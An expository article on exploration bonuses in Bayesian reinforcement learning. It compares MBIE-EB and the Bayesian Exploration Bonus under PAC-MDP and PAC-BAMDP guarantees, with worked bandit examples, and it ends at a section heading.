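# Exploration bonuses from posterior variance and visit counts as approximations to Bayes-optimal behaviour

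## The Bayes-optimal policy and why it is approximated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over time. After each action, the agent observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. When it does not know in advance how its environment responds, each action also yields information that may help it earn more later. The agent therefore faces a trade-off between exploration, which means trying actions to learn about them, and exploitation, which means taking the action that looks best on present evidence. It can overlook a better action if it only exploits, and it loses reward if it never stops exploring.

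Bayesian statistics offers an exact solution in principle. The agent starts with a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, updates it after every observation, and chooses actions to maximise expected reward, accounting for what it will learn and how it will use that knowledge. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the one that solves this problem is called the Bayes-optimal policy. Computing it is rarely feasible outside very small problems. A common substitute that needs much less computation is to plan as if the current average estimate of the environment were correct, and to add an extra reward, called an exploration bonus, wherever the agent is still uncertain.

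### The environment and the agent's belief about it

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. (Some authors drop the discount and count rewards over a fixed horizon of $H$ steps.) If the agent knows all of this, the best value it can achieve from each state satisfies the Bellman equation:

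$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, repeatedly applies this formula until the values converge, and it is fast when there are not too many states.

Now suppose the agent does not know the transition probabilities. The literature mostly keeps the rewards known, which costs no generality according to Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, because additional states can encode unknown rewards. Write $\theta$ for one complete table of transition probabilities. The agent's belief $b$ is a probability distribution over such tables, and after the agent sees a transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

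$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\theta(s'|s,a)$$

With a Dirichlet prior this update reduces to counting. For every state-action pair the agent keeps a positive number $\alpha(s,a,s')$ for each possible next state. Its estimate of a transition probability is that number's share of the total:

$$P(s'|s,a,b) = \frac{\alpha(s,a,s')}{\alpha_0(s,a)}, \qquad \alpha_0(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \alpha(s,a,s')$$

Each observed transition adds one to the matching number, so the starting numbers act like counts of imagined earlier observations. An agent that starts with 1 for each of two outcomes and then sees the first outcome three times estimates its probability at 4/5. If it had started with 100 for each, the same three observations would barely move its estimate from 1/2. With two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution is called the Beta distribution, and Beta(1,1) is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1.

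The simplest such prior gives every state-action pair its own independent Dirichlet distribution. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet, 2012) calls this the flat prior and describes it as useful for analysis but inefficient in practice, because it ignores structure. If two actions have the same transition probabilities, an agent with a flat prior has to learn them twice.

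### The Bellman equation with and without learning

What the agent should do next depends on where it is and on what it believes. The Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) makes this explicit by taking the pair $(s,b)$ as its state. The belief part adds no randomness of its own: once the agent knows which transition occurred, the next belief follows with certainty, so the Bellman equation still needs only a sum over next physical states:

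$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a,b)\, V^*(s',b') \Big]$$

Here $b'$ is the belief after the transition from $s$ to $s'$. A policy that always picks the maximising action is Bayes-optimal. Information has value only because a sharper $b'$ allows better choices later, and the equation includes the reward from those choices without a separate term for curiosity or information.

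The mean MDP is the single MDP that results from averaging all possible MDPs under the current belief. Its transition probabilities are the same $P(s'|s,a,b)$, and its Bellman equation reads:

$$\bar V(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a,b)\, \bar V(s',b) \Big]$$

The only difference is that the last term uses the belief $b$, whereas the BAMDP uses $b'$. *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues, 2006) compares two equations of this form and calls planning with the frozen belief pure exploitation. With the belief frozen, $b$ is a fixed parameter, so ordinary value iteration over the physical states solves the problem.

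An agent that plans this way still learns. In the basic loop that Araya-López and colleagues call EXPLOIT, the agent acts, updates its belief, solves the new mean MDP, and acts again. But each plan treats the current belief as final, although the agent will revise it one step later. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) reports that companies commonly set prices in a similar way, by estimating demand from past sales, charging the best price for that estimate, and repeating. The seller learns only passively, from prices chosen for another purpose, and Harrison and colleagues show that this learning can stop too early and leave profits poor.

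### A worked example with two arms

A bandit is an MDP with one state, and its actions are called arms. Suppose a bandit has two arms. The safe arm always pays 0.55, and the risky arm pays 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The agent's prior over that probability is uniform, so its initial estimate is 0.5. The agent has two pulls and does not discount rewards.

If it plays safe twice, it earns 1.10. Suppose it tries the risky arm first. That pull is worth 0.5 in expectation. With probability one half it pays, the belief becomes Beta(2,1), the estimate rises to 2/3, and the agent pulls the risky arm again. With probability one half it does not pay, the estimate falls to 1/3, and the agent goes over to the safe arm. The total is

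$$0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.55 \approx 1.108$$

so the Bayes-optimal policy tries the risky arm first. The margin is thin because 0.55 lies just below the point at which the two plans tie, a safe payment of 5/9, or about 0.556.

A planner in the mean MDP compares 0.5 with 0.55 at every step of its imagined future. It never reckons with an estimate of 2/3, since its belief does not move while it plans, and it pulls the safe arm. The safe arm's payment carries no information about the risky arm, so the belief is the same at the next step and so is the decision. However many pulls remain, this agent never explores. Its loss grows with the horizon, as the same backward calculation shows for slightly longer problems:

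| Pulls remaining | Safe arm every time | Risky arm first, best choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.100 | 1.108 |
| 3 | 1.650 | 1.725 |
| 4 | 2.200 | 2.342 |

Never trying the risky arm loses even more reward over a very long run. Under the uniform prior, the risky arm is better with probability 0.45. Someone who knew its true success probability from the start would average about 0.651 per pull, compared with 0.55 for the agent that never tries it.

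### Why exact planning is intractable

The two-pull problem is easy because the belief has only two possible successors and planning stops once one of them is reached. For an MDP in which every transition is possible, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, count $|S|^t$ reachable pairs of state and belief at horizon $t$. With five states and ten steps, that is nearly ten million. Ordinary planning copes with long horizons because an agent keeps returning to the same states and can reuse their values. With a Dirichlet prior, the agent never returns to the same belief, because every step adds one to some count and no count ever falls.

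Poupart and colleagues proved that the optimal value function is exactly the upper envelope of a set of polynomials in the unknown transition probabilities. It is still hard to compute, because each further step of lookahead multiplies the number of terms in a polynomial by roughly the number of states, and the number of terms therefore grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Their algorithm, BEETLE, replaces each long polynomial with a shorter one that is close to it, so its solution is also approximate.

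Complexity theory gives another reason to approximate. *Bayes-CPACE* (2018) cites proofs that finding an optimal policy over the whole belief space is PSPACE-complete for a finite horizon (believed to be harder than NP-complete) and undecidable for an infinite one. These are worst-case results about planning under hidden information in general. A BAMDP is a special case, so they do not settle how hard any particular BAMDP is. *VariBASed* (De Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) still describes both tracking the belief and planning with it as typically intractable, and says that existing deep-learning approximations take a lot of resources to train. Its method combines an approximate belief with a sampling-based search, and on a single graphics processor it uses data and running time more efficiently than earlier methods.

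Bandits are the well-known exception. Taken together, the beliefs about $K$ arms form a state space that grows exponentially in $K$, but John Gittins proved in 1979 that the agent can treat each arm separately. It computes one number per arm, the Gittins index, and pulls the arm with the largest. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the definition

$$G_i = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t R_i(t)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\big]}$$

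where $R_i(t)$ is the reward from the arm's pull at time $t$ and $\tau$ is a stopping time, a rule for giving up on the arm that may depend on the results so far. The index is thus the best average reward per unit of discounted time that the arm can offer to someone free to abandon it. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the same number as a comparison with a certain alternative: it is the sure payment at which the agent would be indifferent between taking the payment and pulling the arm.

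A Bayes-optimal agent will pull an arm with a lower estimated mean than a sure alternative if the arm's index is high enough. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) considers a sure arm that pays 0.5 and an unknown arm, with a discount factor of 0.95. When the belief about the unknown arm is Beta(17,19), its estimated chance of paying is 0.47, but its index is 0.5044, so the Bayes-optimal policy pulls it. Pulling the unknown arm first is worth 10.088 in total, compared with 10.0836 for pulling the sure arm once beforehand. Approximate planners have difficulty with gaps this small. The paper's sampling method converges to the correct choice, but slowly in such cases.

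The theorem requires the arms to be independent and each arm to stay unchanged while the agent pulls another. In an MDP with several states, an action moves the agent and changes what it can do next, so there are no separate arms to rank. Much smaller changes also break the result. Scully and Terenin discuss a problem in which an agent pays to open boxes and then keeps the contents of one. An index rule solves this problem, but it becomes NP-hard if the agent may also take a box without opening it, because whether a box is worth inspecting then depends on the other boxes.

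The form of discounting matters as well. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a counterexample to the index rule's optimality with two pulls and no discounting. The first arm has an expected payoff of 0, and the agent is less uncertain about the second. The index rule chooses the second arm once that arm's expected payoff exceeds about 0.082, but the Bayes-optimal policy chooses it only above about 0.116. In the paper's simulations with two arms and short horizons, the two strategies nevertheless behaved almost identically.

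### The exploration bonus

Since the planner in the mean MDP goes wrong in one specific place, it is natural to ask what would repair it. Adding and subtracting the same quantity in the Bellman equation of the BAMDP gives

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \underbrace{\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a,b)\big(V^*(s',b') - V^*(s',b)\big)}_{\text{expected gain from the change of belief}} + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a,b)\, V^*(s',b) \Big]$$

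Without the middle term, this equation has the same form as the one for the mean MDP. So if the agent received that term as an extra reward for each state-action pair, planning in the mean MDP would yield the Bayes-optimal action. In the two-arm example, the term for the first risky pull is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.55 - 0.55$, or about 0.058. The risky arm starts 0.05 behind the safe one, so adding this term puts it slightly ahead.

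The catch is that the term contains $V^*$, the very function that the agent cannot compute. An exploration bonus is a stand-in for it: a quantity that the agent can read off its current belief, large where it knows little and shrinking as evidence accumulates. The planner then solves

$$\tilde V(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + B(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a,b)\, \tilde V(s',b) \Big]$$

where $R$ is the task reward, $B$ is the bonus, and their sum is the internal reward. The belief is frozen again, so value iteration works as before. The bonus also travels. An uncertain state several steps away raises the value of every state on the way to it, and the agent will make the journey to reach it.

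Most designers choose $B$ large enough to make the planner optimistic, meaning that the value it computes is at least as high as the value they compare it with. Optimism gives a simple argument for why the agent does not stay ignorant. If the action with the highest inflated value is as good as it looks, the agent collects the reward; if not, it gathers evidence, the bonus shrinks, and the value comes down. The drawback is that a bonus deliberately changes the reward, and Ma and Lee (2025) warn in *EUBRL* that even small errors in the reward can spread through the value function and lead to unnecessary exploration.

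### PAC-MDP and PAC-BAMDP

To say that a bonus works well, one needs something to compare the resulting agent with, and the literature uses two different benchmarks. The older one is the optimal policy for the true MDP, the policy of someone who knew the real transition probabilities from the start. Araya-López and colleagues, following Poupart, call it the utopic policy. An algorithm is PAC-MDP (the first three letters stand for "probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy $\mathcal{A}_t$ that it follows at time $t$ satisfies

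$$V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t) \ge V^*(s_t) - \epsilon$$

on all but a limited number of steps. Both values refer to the true MDP, and the limit must be polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$, and the horizon or $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bad steps need not come first. As Kolter and Ng note, an algorithm may behave well for a long time and then make a run of poor choices.

The number of steps that fall short by more than $\epsilon$ is the algorithm's sample complexity. Ma and Lee distinguish it from regret, the sum of all shortfalls, and note that one can be low without the other being low. They also cite a lower bound on the sample complexity that any algorithm can guarantee, of order $|S||A| / (\epsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^3)$ up to logarithmic factors. For five states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 1$, with values of up to 20, the bound is 80,000 steps before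 constants and logarithms. This gives a rough idea of how much exploration the standard can require, although the bound concerns the hardest environments of a given size and many are easier.

Kolter and Ng introduced the other benchmark, which they called near-Bayesian; Araya-López and colleagues named it PAC-BAMDP. It replaces the true MDP with the agent's own belief. The Bayesian value of a policy $\pi$ is its average value over all the MDPs that the agent considers possible:

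$$\mathbb{V}^{\pi}(s,b) = \int V^{\pi}_{\theta}(s)\, b(\theta)\, d\theta$$

An algorithm is PAC-BAMDP if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it satisfies $\mathbb{V}^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t,b_t) \ge \mathbb{V}^*(s_t,b_t) - \epsilon$ on all but polynomially many steps, where $\mathbb{V}^*$ is the value of the Bayes-optimal policy. Araya-López and colleagues explain that this definition allows approximation because the Bayes-optimal policy takes too much computation to find, even though it requires no more data than the agent already has. The utopic policy, which is optimal for the true MDP, is approximated because no agent can identify it from a finite amount of data.

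The Bayes-optimal policy may never find the policy that is optimal in the true MDP, so the two benchmarks can differ permanently. This is because, as *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) explains, a Bayes-optimal policy is the best policy on the assumption that the true MDP was drawn from the agent's prior. Some of the shortfall is temporary. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who loses time in the first run by braking a few times to find out how slippery the track is. The rest can be permanent. If the risky arm in the two-pull example actually gives a reward nine times in ten, the first pull still fails one time in ten, and the Bayes-optimal agent then moves to the worse arm and stays there.

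More time does not by itself solve this problem. Economists have studied it since 1974, when Michael Rothschild showed that a seller who chooses among a finite set of prices and follows the optimal policy for discounted profits may never learn the true demand. Harrison and colleagues give an example in which a seller can get stuck between two possible demand curves. The curves cross at a price of 1, where half of all customers buy under either curve, so a seller who charges 1 learns nothing about which is true. The best price is about 0.78 on one curve and 1.33 on the other, so charging 1 gives up 6 to 8 percent of the attainable revenue. Andrew McLennan had already proved in 1984 that prices can settle at an uninformative point of this kind even under the optimal discounted policy. For bandits, *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* (Berry, Chen and colleagues, 1997) reports a result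 by Banks and Sundaram that, under discounting, whenever an optimal strategy selects an arm, it has a positive probability of selecting that arm forever.

Discounting is essential to these results. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) calls it a myth that the Gittins index leads to incomplete learning in general, and cites a 1981 proof that learning is complete in the undiscounted case. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) shows that, for bandits with finitely many possible payoffs and under the paper's assumptions, the average discounted payoff of every Bayes-optimal policy approaches that of the truly best arm as the discount factor tends to one, uniformly over the possible truths. The permanent mistakes therefore arise because an impatient agent stops trying an arm when it expects another trial to lose more immediate payoff than it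 would gain in discounted future payoff.

At any fixed discount factor or horizon, however, the mistakes remain possible, and a designer has to decide whether to count them as failures. They are failures under the PAC-MDP standard but not under the PAC-BAMDP standard. Kolter and Ng proved that the PAC-MDP standard also rules out every bonus that shrinks faster than one over the square root of the visit count.

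## Bonuses that shrink with the number of visits: MBIE-EB and the Bayesian Exploration Bonus

The simplest measure of how much an agent knows about an action is how many times it has tried it. Two well-studied exploration bonuses depend almost entirely on this count. For an action that the agent has taken $n$ times in a given state, MBIE-EB uses a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and satisfies the PAC-MDP standard. The Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB) shrinks roughly as $1/n$ and satisfies the PAC-BAMDP standard.

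Both rates come from basic facts about averages. The average of $n$ observations typically misses the true mean by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, while one further observation shifts the average by an amount of order $1/n$. MBIE-EB's bonus compensates for possible error in the agent's estimates, while BEB's covers only what the agent could still learn in time to use it, which is much less once the agent has some experience.

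### MBIE-EB

In a bandit, an agent can explore by interval estimation: it builds a confidence interval around the average payoff of each arm and pulls the arm whose interval reaches highest. Either the arm is good or the interval is wide, and in the second case the pull is informative. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, carried this idea over to MDPs. Their main algorithm, MBIE, considers every MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities lie inside the agent's confidence intervals, and plans in whichever of them promises the most. That requires a search over probability distributions inside every planning step. MBIE-EB (the last two letters stand for "exploration bonus") replaces the search with a bonus:

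$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}} + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s,a) \max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a')$$

Here $\tilde Q(s,a)$ is the value that the agent computes for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\hat R$ is the average reward it has seen, and $\hat P$ is the observed frequency of each next state. There is no prior, so this is not a Bayesian method, but the planning problem has the same form as before: one fixed MDP with an altered reward. The guarantee holds for

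$$\beta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac12 \ln\frac{2|S||A|m}{\delta}}$$

where $m$ is a cap on the data. After $m$ visits to a state-action pair, the agent ignores any further observations of it. Strehl and Littman impose the cap mainly for the sake of the proof, which needs the agent to change its policy only a limited number of times. In their experiments the algorithm did better with a very large cap or none.

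The proof that MBIE-EB is optimistic also shows where the square root comes from. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the true value of taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Each time the agent takes that action, add the reward it receives to the discounted optimal value of the state it reaches. The agent cannot compute this sum, because it does not know $V^*$, but the proof needs only two facts about it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the sum lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and its expected value is exactly $Q^*(s,a)$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expectation, then gives

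$$\Pr\Big[\,Q^*(s,a) - \text{average of } n \text{ sums} \ge \frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\,\Big] \le e^{-2\beta^2(1-\gamma)^2} = \frac{\delta}{2|S||A|m}$$

By a union bound over the $|S||A|m$ combinations of a state-action pair and a visit count, the average never falls short by more than the bonus, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. If value iteration starts from the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, its estimates then never drop below $Q^*$.

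Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent observations, but an agent's observations in an MDP may not be independent. Strehl and Littman give an example with three states. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability, and nothing leads out of state 3. An agent that has observed $m$ departures from state 2 must have returned to state 1 after each of the first $m-1$, so it estimates the probability of returning as either 1 or $(m-1)/m$, although the true probability is 1/2. The proof still works because such histories are rare. The agent's chance of seeing any particular sequence of $m$ outcomes is at most the chance of drawing that sequence independently.

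With this $\beta$ and a suitable $m$, Strehl and Littman prove that MBIE-EB is PAC-MDP. Leaving out logarithms, the number of steps on which it falls short of the optimal policy for the true MDP by more than $\epsilon$ is at most of order

$$\frac{|S|^2|A|}{\epsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}$$

The same bound holds for R-MAX, an older algorithm that treats each state-action pair as maximally valuable until it has $m$ observations of it, then uses the empirical estimates alone. A gradually shrinking bonus therefore has no advantage in terms of this bound, but it does in practice. In a bandit, R-MAX tries every arm $m$ times, however bad the early results, while MBIE-EB can stop trying a poor arm as soon as its average plus bonus falls below that of another.

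Strehl and Littman saw this difference in SixArms, a small test problem with six actions that lead with different probabilities to rooms with different rewards. MBIE-EB soon ruled out the poor actions. Depending on $m$, R-MAX either settled too early on an inferior policy or wasted many trials on actions that were clearly worse. In RiverSwim, where an agent must swim upstream through six states to reach a large reward, both algorithms found the reward efficiently.

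The experimenters searched for the values of $\beta$ that gave these results. The best value in RiverSwim was 0.4 times the largest reward. With $\delta = 0.05$ and their discount factor of 0.95, the formula gives at least 35 times the largest reward even for $m = 1$, so the guarantee requires a bonus almost ninety times as large as the best one.

### Optimism, accuracy and a limited number of escapes

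Proofs of this kind share a pattern, which Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, turned into a general theorem. Let $V_t$ be the value function that the agent has computed at step $t$ and $\pi_t$ the policy that looks best according to it. Call a state-action pair known once the agent has enough observations of it. Then imagine an MDP $M_K$ that agrees with the true MDP on all known pairs and, for every other pair, simply pays out the value that the agent has assigned to it. The theorem has three conditions:

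1. Optimism: $V_t(s) \ge V^*(s) - \epsilon$, so the agent never underrates its prospects by much.
2. Accuracy: $V_t(s) - V^{\pi_t}_{M_K}(s) \le \epsilon$, so any serious overestimate must come from unknown pairs.
3. A limited number of escapes: over the whole run, the number of visits to unknown pairs plus the number of changes to the agent's value estimates is at most some number $\zeta$.

To see why these suffice, choose a horizon $H$ so long that rewards beyond it change a discounted value by at most $\epsilon$. Let $p$ be the probability that within the next $H$ steps the agent visits an unknown pair or changes an estimate. If neither happens, its experience in the true MDP is the same as it would be in $M_K$. If one does, the loss is at most $2V_{\max}$, where $V_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the values. Hence

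$$V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t) \;\ge\; V^{\pi_t}_{M_K}(s_t) - \epsilon - 2V_{\max}\,p \;\ge\; V_t(s_t) - 2\epsilon - 2V_{\max}\,p \;\ge\; V^*(s_t) - 3\epsilon - 2V_{\max}\,p$$

The second inequality uses accuracy and the third uses optimism. When $p$ is below $\epsilon/(2V_{\max})$, the agent is within $4\epsilon$ of the optimum. When $p$ is larger, the agent may be doing badly, but it has an appreciable chance of learning something soon. Strehl and colleagues compare this to tossing a weighted coin that can come up heads at most $\zeta$ times in the whole run. With high probability, the heads run out after on the order of $\zeta H V_{\max}/\epsilon$ such steps, up to a logarithmic factor. The agent can fall short by more than $4\epsilon$ only on those steps.

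MBIE-EB has $|S||A|$ state-action pairs, each with $m$ useful visits. For the estimated transition probabilities to be close enough to the true ones, $m$ must be of order $|S|/(\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$. Multiplying $|S||A|m$ by $H$ and $V_{\max}$, which are each about $1/(1-\gamma)$, and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the bound above.

Without optimism, the last inequality fails, and the agent can undervalue a good action, avoid it, and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

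### The Bayesian Exploration Bonus

Kolter and Ng kept the pattern and changed the benchmark. BEB plans in the mean MDP of the agent's current belief, with a bonus that depends on the total Dirichlet count $\alpha_0(s,a)$:

$$\tilde V_H(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{1+\alpha_0(s,a)} + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a,b)\,\tilde V_{H-1}(s',b) \Big]$$

"Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time" uses a horizon of $H$ steps without discounting and known rewards between 0 and 1. The count $\alpha_0$ includes both real visits and the prior's imagined observations, so an agent with a confident prior receives a small bonus from the start.

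For this agent, optimism means computing a value at least as high as that of the Bayes-optimal policy starting from the same belief. The bonus therefore has to cover the most that future changes of belief could be worth, which depends on how far a Dirichlet estimate can move.

Suppose the agent observes an outcome whose count is $\alpha_j$. The estimated probability of that outcome rises from $\alpha_j/\alpha_0$ to $(\alpha_j+1)/(\alpha_0+1)$, and the other probabilities fall by the same amount in total. Adding up the absolute changes gives

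$$\sum_{s'} \big|P(s'|s,a,b') - P(s'|s,a,b)\big| = \frac{2(\alpha_0-\alpha_j)}{\alpha_0(\alpha_0+1)} \le \frac{2}{1+\alpha_0}$$

For a coin with a Beta(1,1) prior, one success raises the estimated probability of success from 1/2 to 2/3. The probabilities of success and failure each change by 1/6, so the total change is 1/3, below the limit of 2/3.

Within a horizon of $H$ steps, the agent makes at most $H$ observations, so its estimates for a given pair can move by at most $2H/(1+\alpha_0)$ in total. Replacing the updated probabilities with the frozen ones at some step of the plan changes the expected future reward by at most this amount times the largest reward still available, which is at most $H$. The product is

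$$\frac{2H^2}{1+\alpha_0(s,a)}$$

A bonus of this size at every step makes up for the missing updates, so $\tilde V_H(s,b) \ge V^*_H(s,b)$ by induction over the steps of the plan. This is why Kolter and Ng chose $\beta = 2H^2$.

The argument is loose in two places. First, moving probability from one outcome to another can raise an expected value by at most half the total absolute change times the range of values, since every gain in one probability is a loss in another. Second, an agent that has made many of its $H$ observations has few rewards left to collect. The number of observations made and the number of rewards to come add up to at most $H$, so their product is at most $H^2/4$. With these two corrections, the same induction works for $\beta = H^2/4$, which is 9 for a horizon of six steps, compared with 72 for $2H^2$.

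### What Kolter and Ng proved about BEB

Their first theorem is the PAC-BAMDP guarantee. Let the agent use $\beta = 2H^2$, and let it stop updating its belief about a state-action pair once $\alpha_0(s,a)$ exceeds $4H^3/\epsilon$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its policy is within $\epsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal one for its current belief on all but

$$O\!\left(\frac{|S||A|H^6}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{|S||A|}{\delta}\right)$$

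steps. The stopping rule has the same purpose as the cap $m$ in MBIE-EB. It makes the agent discard evidence, so the "current belief" in the theorem is no longer the full posterior once a pair has reached the limit.

The proof follows the pattern and treats a pair as known once its count reaches $m = 4H^3/\epsilon$. On a known pair the bonus is at most $2H^2/m = \epsilon/(2H)$, so over $H$ steps the bonuses inflate the value by at most $\epsilon/2$. Limiting the bonus to $H$ per step preserves optimism, so visits to unknown pairs can add at most $H^2$ to the shortfall. If the chance of such a visit within the next $H$ steps is at most $\epsilon/(2H^2)$, these visits add at most another $\epsilon/2$, and the total shortfall is at most $\epsilon$. If the chance is higher, the agent will soon add to the count of an unknown pair, which can happen only $|S||A|m$ times. Multiplying these $|S||A|m$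 visits by $2H^2/\epsilon$, for the expected number of attempts per visit, and by $H$, for the length of each attempt, gives the bound.

The accuracy condition explains why BEB's theorem requires less data than MBIE-EB's. MBIE-EB has to learn transition probabilities that are close to the true ones, while BEB only has to match a policy that relies on the same belief. That belief can be wrong, as long as further observations could not change it enough to add much value.

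Kolter and Ng compare their bound with a standard PAC-MDP bound of order $|S|^2|A|H^6/\epsilon^3$, which is larger by a factor of $|S|/\epsilon$. They point out that the two bounds are not directly comparable, since the bounds count shortfalls from different policies. The lower power of $|S|$ also does not depend on the Bayesian benchmark. Strehl and colleagues report a PAC-MDP bound that is linear in the number of states for Delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that stores values without a transition model, although its dependence on the accuracy and the horizon is worse. A modified version of R-MAX later achieved a linear bound too.

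For a problem with five states, two actions and a horizon of six, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, BEB's bound is

$$5 \cdot 2 \cdot 6^6 \cdot \ln 200 \approx 2.5 \text{ million steps}$$

before the constant factor. These are the dimensions of Kolter and Ng's own experiment, which lasted 5,000 steps. The theorem allows every one of those steps to be a bad one. The stopping rule would hardly have come into play either, since it takes effect at 864 counts per pair, or 8,640 over all ten pairs. The guarantee establishes that the number of bad steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It does not predict how the algorithm performs in a run of realistic length.

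### How a fast-shrinking bonus can lose the better arm for ever

Kolter and Ng's second theorem shows that an algorithm cannot be PAC-MDP if its exploration bonus shrinks too fast. If the bonus is at most $\beta/n^p$ for some constant $\beta$ and some $p > 1/2$, there is an MDP in which, with probability above 0.15, the algorithm falls short of the optimal policy by more than a fixed amount $\epsilon_0$ on an unlimited number of steps. BEB's bonus meets this condition with $p = 1$, so BEB is not PAC-MDP.

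The proof needs only a two-armed bandit. The risky arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, but the agent does not know this probability. The safe arm always gives a reward of $3/4 - \epsilon_0$, which the agent knows. The best policy is to pull the risky arm every time.

After $n$ pulls of the risky arm, the agent values it at its average payoff so far plus a bonus of at most $\beta/n^p$. If the average is $2\beta/n^p$ or more below 3/4, the bonus makes up at most half of the deficit, and the agent still undervalues the arm by at least $\beta/n^p$. Slud's inequality gives a lower limit on the probability of such bad luck, whereas Hoeffding's gives an upper one:

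$$\Pr\Big[\tfrac34 - \text{average} \ge \frac{2\beta}{n^p}\Big] \ge 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{8\beta}{\sqrt3\; n^{\,p-1/2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Because $p$ is greater than 1/2, the fraction in brackets shrinks as $n$ grows. It reaches 1 at

$$n_0 = \left(\frac{8\beta}{\sqrt3}\right)^{2/(2p-1)}$$

and $1-\Phi(1)$ is about 0.159. Now set $\epsilon_0 = \beta/n_0^p$. With probability above 0.15, the agent either has already given up the risky arm by its $n_0$-th pull or now values it no higher than the safe one. Once it switches to the safe arm, it never returns, because the risky arm's average, visit count and bonus all stay where they are.

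The exponent 1/2 is the dividing line because chance moves an average by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. A bonus that shrinks faster than that eventually becomes too small to offset an ordinary run of bad results. At $p = 1/2$ the fraction no longer depends on $n$, and the designer can make the probability of failure as small as desired by choosing a large enough $\beta$, as MBIE-EB does. Adding a prior does not make a faster-shrinking bonus sufficient, because the prior's imagined observations shift the estimate by an amount of order $1/n$, which is no more than a somewhat larger $\beta$ would add.

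Kolter and Ng also express the example as an MDP with known rewards by replacing the two payoffs of the risky arm with two states, one that pays 1 and one that pays 0. As printed, this version makes the safe action better, because it pays at every step while the risky action takes two steps to pay and return. This is easily fixed by sending the safe action through an intermediate state as well, so that both actions take two steps.

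The loss in this example is small. For $p = 1$ and $\beta = 2.5$, the value that did best in Kolter and Ng's experiment, $n_0$ is about 133 pulls and $\epsilon_0$ is about 0.019 per pull, or 2.5 percent of the better arm's reward. For $\beta = 72$, $n_0$ is about 110,600 pulls and $\epsilon_0$ is about 0.00065. A larger $\beta$ delays the mistake and reduces the loss per pull, but cannot rule the mistake out.

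Both theorems apply to BEB without contradiction because they compare its policy with different policies. When the unlucky agent with $\beta = 2.5$ gives up on the risky arm after 133 pulls, its average from that arm is at most 0.7125, while the safe arm gives a reward of 0.731. If the horizon is six steps, a Bayes-optimal agent with this record could pull the risky arm five more times and still use the results for one last choice. But even five successes would raise the average only to about 0.723, so no result could make the risky arm look better within the horizon. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore pulls the safe arm too. BEB does as well as the Bayes-optimal agent here, although both get 0.019 less reward per pull than an agent that knows the true probability.

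Kolter and Ng therefore state that the exact Bayesian policy is not PAC-MDP either. The seller who never learns the true demand makes the same kind of mistake. An algorithm that reliably avoided such mistakes would have to explore more than the Bayes-optimal policy, and would earn less in expectation under the agent's prior.

### The chain problem

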